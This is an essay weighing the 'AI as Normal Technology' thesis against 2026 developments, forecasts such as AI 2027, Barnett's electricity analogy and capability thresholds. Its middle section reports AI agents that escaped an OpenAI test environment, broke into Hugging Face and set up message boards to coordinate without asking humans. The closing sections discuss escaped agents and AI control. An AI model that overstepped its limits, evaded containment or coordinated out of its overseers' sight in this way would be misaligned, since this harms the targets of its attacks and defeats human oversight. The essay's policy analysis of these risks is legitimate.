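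"AI as Normal Technology" calls for policies that at least do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Yet it cautiously recommends promoting downloadable models, and admits that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. It advises governments to stay ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model from thousands of private computers. Banning such models would also do harm if AI is normal, because it would concentrate power in a few companies for no good reason. So a government has to decide how likely each view is to be right, and it can't do that without the kind of probability estimate the paper treats as unreliable.

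### How the view fared in 2026

The economy mostly behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. They report that Thompson found in May 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Tyler Cowen, in a keynote described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), expected AI to raise growth only from about 2 to 2.5 per cent because of human bottlenecks.

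In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said that Americans had needed 40 years to distribute electricity well. He expected AI to take less time, but much more than a year or two. He also predicted the decline of a whole class of well-paid professionals and said that anyone agnostic about so large a change ought to be worried, since things feel pretty good now. This is closer to what he told Rob Wiblin in 2018 than to his 2023 call to take the plunge.

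Some evidence suggests that adoption can be faster than the slow view implies. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their guide that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. At least some of the delay therefore came from a clumsy product, which OpenAI could fix with one release. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, one participant argued that AI companies' revenue, which points to fast adoption, was better evidence than stories about businesses struggling to use the products.

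Adoption is also faster in some places than the average suggests. Anthropic says that Claude already writes most of the company's code. Slow adoption in hospitals does not delay research at AI companies, and people worry most about automated research.

The argument about safety fared worse over the year. The guide's restatement of the thesis includes the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, and no customer had to adopt a product or change a workflow first. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and the same is true of an agent that gets out of its test environment.

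The agents also set up message boards to coordinate with each other. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, repeats the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that none of them asked a human whether this was allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed AI systems that learn when to refer a decision to a person among the promising methods of control, but these agents apparently hadn't learned to do so.

Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) interprets such attacks less alarmingly, as "leaks, not heists". The model had been trained to be unusually persistent, its safeguards against hacking were off, and the container around it was weak. This explanation fits the view of AI as a normal technology fairly well. So does OpenAI's response, which relied on the kinds of ordinary control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

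The incident counts against their claim in the guide that controlling AI without solving alignment doesn't seem "particularly hard", though it doesn't show that control is impossible. One of the world's richest AI companies failed to control its AI in July and again in September. They had also expected people to stay in control mainly because of market forces, but OpenAI greatly strengthened its controls only after the accident.

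The incident also made it harder to call some restrictions extraordinary. Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* linked lawmakers' interest to the attack. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down their own agents would respond to a demonstrated harm, apply to the companies responsible and go through the normal legislative process.

### What both sides agree would not be normal

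The best-known opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. It came out in April 2025, the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, and describes AI companies automating their own research and then rapidly building superintelligence. In November 2025, three of its authors signed a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini organised.

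Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Such AI could do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

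Each side adds a qualification. *AI 2027* holds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before it reaches strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think their approach might still work if strong AGI arrived gradually, but they consider that future too distant to plan for.

So they accept the conditional in the threshold argument, at least for a fast arrival, and mainly disagree about when and how AI could reach the threshold. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and expected progress to speed up dramatically once AI had fully automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would need long experience of the real world. If they are right, people would see it coming as AI took over one kind of work after another, but otherwise outsiders might get very little warning.

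Both sides want AI companies to be open about their progress, and both think a secret burst of rapid improvement could be catastrophic. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own. They disagree about how long other controls can make up for failures of alignment. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

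The statement's shared prediction that AI will mostly be a tool before strong AGI, unable to work autonomously for long periods, already looks doubtful. By May 2026, the most capable models had outgrown METR's tests of how long a task they can complete. Completing long tasks doesn't show that a model can run unsupervised for weeks, but agents that organise an unauthorised attack are not much like tools. AI may be closer to strong AGI than both sides thought, or it may be able to work independently long before it meets the rest of their definition.

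Narayanan and Kapoor have since emphasized their exception more. In their September 2025 guide, they said the thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In his July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He also wrote in the talk's outline that he is not losing sleep over that possibility.

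The following month, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an essay that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Their early evidence from two case studies is better than speculation, but we can infer little from it about the next generation of models.

Narayanan has also become more definite about how much AI will do. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will eventually do any task that someone can specify precisely. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify, partly because they will not want to leave AI to deal with surprises. His case now depends more on what people will refuse to hand over to AI than on what AI can't do.

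### Barnett's comparison with electricity

Matthew Barnett makes nearly the opposite objection to the threshold argument. He thinks the exception for AI will become less credible over time because AI will be far more important than other technologies. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise economic growth about tenfold or more. It would then produce most new inventions and most improvements in living standards. He argues that pausing AI today is like pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too.

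Barnett and Cowen can't both be right about growth. If AI adds only half a percentage point a year to growth, as Cowen expects, a three-year pause that removed all of that gain would leave output about 1.5 per cent lower. A pause would be very expensive only if AI transformed the economy, and it would then be much harder to call AI a normal technology.

One reader replied that they expected growth above 5 per cent a year even if a pause kept AI's basic intelligence at its 2027 level, because companies would still be finding uses for existing models, especially in robots. Barnett was very sceptical. He pointed out that a pause enforced by limiting the supply of AI chips would also slow robotics, since developers train robots partly in computer simulations.

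Even a costly pause would mostly postpone the gains. Suppose AI would have raised growth to 20 per cent a year, and a three-year pause cut it to 5 per cent. By the end of the pause, output would be about a third lower than without it. If growth then returned to 20 per cent, the economy would stay a little over two years behind. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much the pause reduces the risk of extinction. Another reader made the same point about Barnett's comparison, arguing that people should accept lower growth for a notably better chance of survival, a choice they never faced with electricity.

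Barnett also denies that AI is the first technology to threaten the world. Hunter-gatherers might have seen farming as the end of everything that mattered to them, and many would have been right. Farming led to wars, slavery and the loss of entire cultures, but human life went on and, in his view, became better overall. He thinks the lives of AI systems will matter too, so human extinction would be a terrible tragedy but not the end of all value. He expects people and AI to live together peacefully, and says he is happy to take the same trade his ancestors took.

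A reader answered that those ancestors planted crops because they expected their children to eat the bread. They would probably have refused if they had known farming would lead to their replacement. Another reader pointed out that most hunter-gatherers never chose to farm, because farmers outnumbered them and then killed or displaced them. Barnett replied that most people alive today are not developing AI either. This is true, but it makes the comparison more worrying, because it puts most of humanity in the position of the hunter-gatherers.

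The example supports precaution more than it supports Barnett's position. A tribe that lost its land and its people could not correct the mistake afterwards, and it would have been right to resist. Farming looks like a change for the better mainly to the descendants of those who survived it. For human extinction to look good in the same way, AI systems would have to be conscious and live well, and people would have to accept them as heirs. One critic thinks that killing humanity would show that the systems were not worthy successors. Someone who cares about particular people, including their own children, can also object to extinction however happy the successors are.

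### Drawing a line on a continuum

In his DeepMind talk, Cowen accepted that very powerful AI is coming but called it "a continuum rather than a discrete point". If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, any line between safe and dangerous models may seem arbitrary.

People often draw useful lines on continuous quantities. A car travelling at 31 miles an hour has only about 7 per cent more energy than one travelling at 30, and no driver suddenly becomes dangerous at 31. But at 60 the car has four times as much energy as at 30, so a town needs a speed limit, though it could reasonably choose 28 or 32 instead of 30.

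Speed limits have advantages that a limit on AI would lack. Speed is a single quantity that anyone can measure, and officials have records of millions of crashes to guide them, but there is no such history for AI. An AI system may be excellent at hacking and poor at booking flights, so a limit based on general capability could miss the ability that matters.

What remains of the objection therefore mostly supports setting several thresholds, each based on a particular dangerous ability, and tightening precautions in steps. If the rules went from almost none to a complete ban at a single point, a small measurement error would have very serious consequences.

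*AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) makes a stronger version of the objection, arguing that no level of capability leads to sudden effects because the effects depend on how people use AI. On this view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. Speed limits suggest only a partial reply. Towns set lower limits near schools, where the same speed does more harm, and rules for AI could likewise depend on what a system can reach, such as the open internet or a bank's computers, as well as on what it can do. After the break-in at Hugging Face, those rules would also have to cover use inside AI companies.

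A continuous quantity can also have a natural threshold. If each splitting atom in a nuclear reactor causes an average of 0.99 further splits, the reaction dies away. At 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand rounds. Cunningham and colleagues define a similar threshold for automated AI research, the point at which it would start to speed up by itself. Capability could rise smoothly until then. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits might still delay the effects on jobs and growth, but they would do much less to delay an agent that had escaped.
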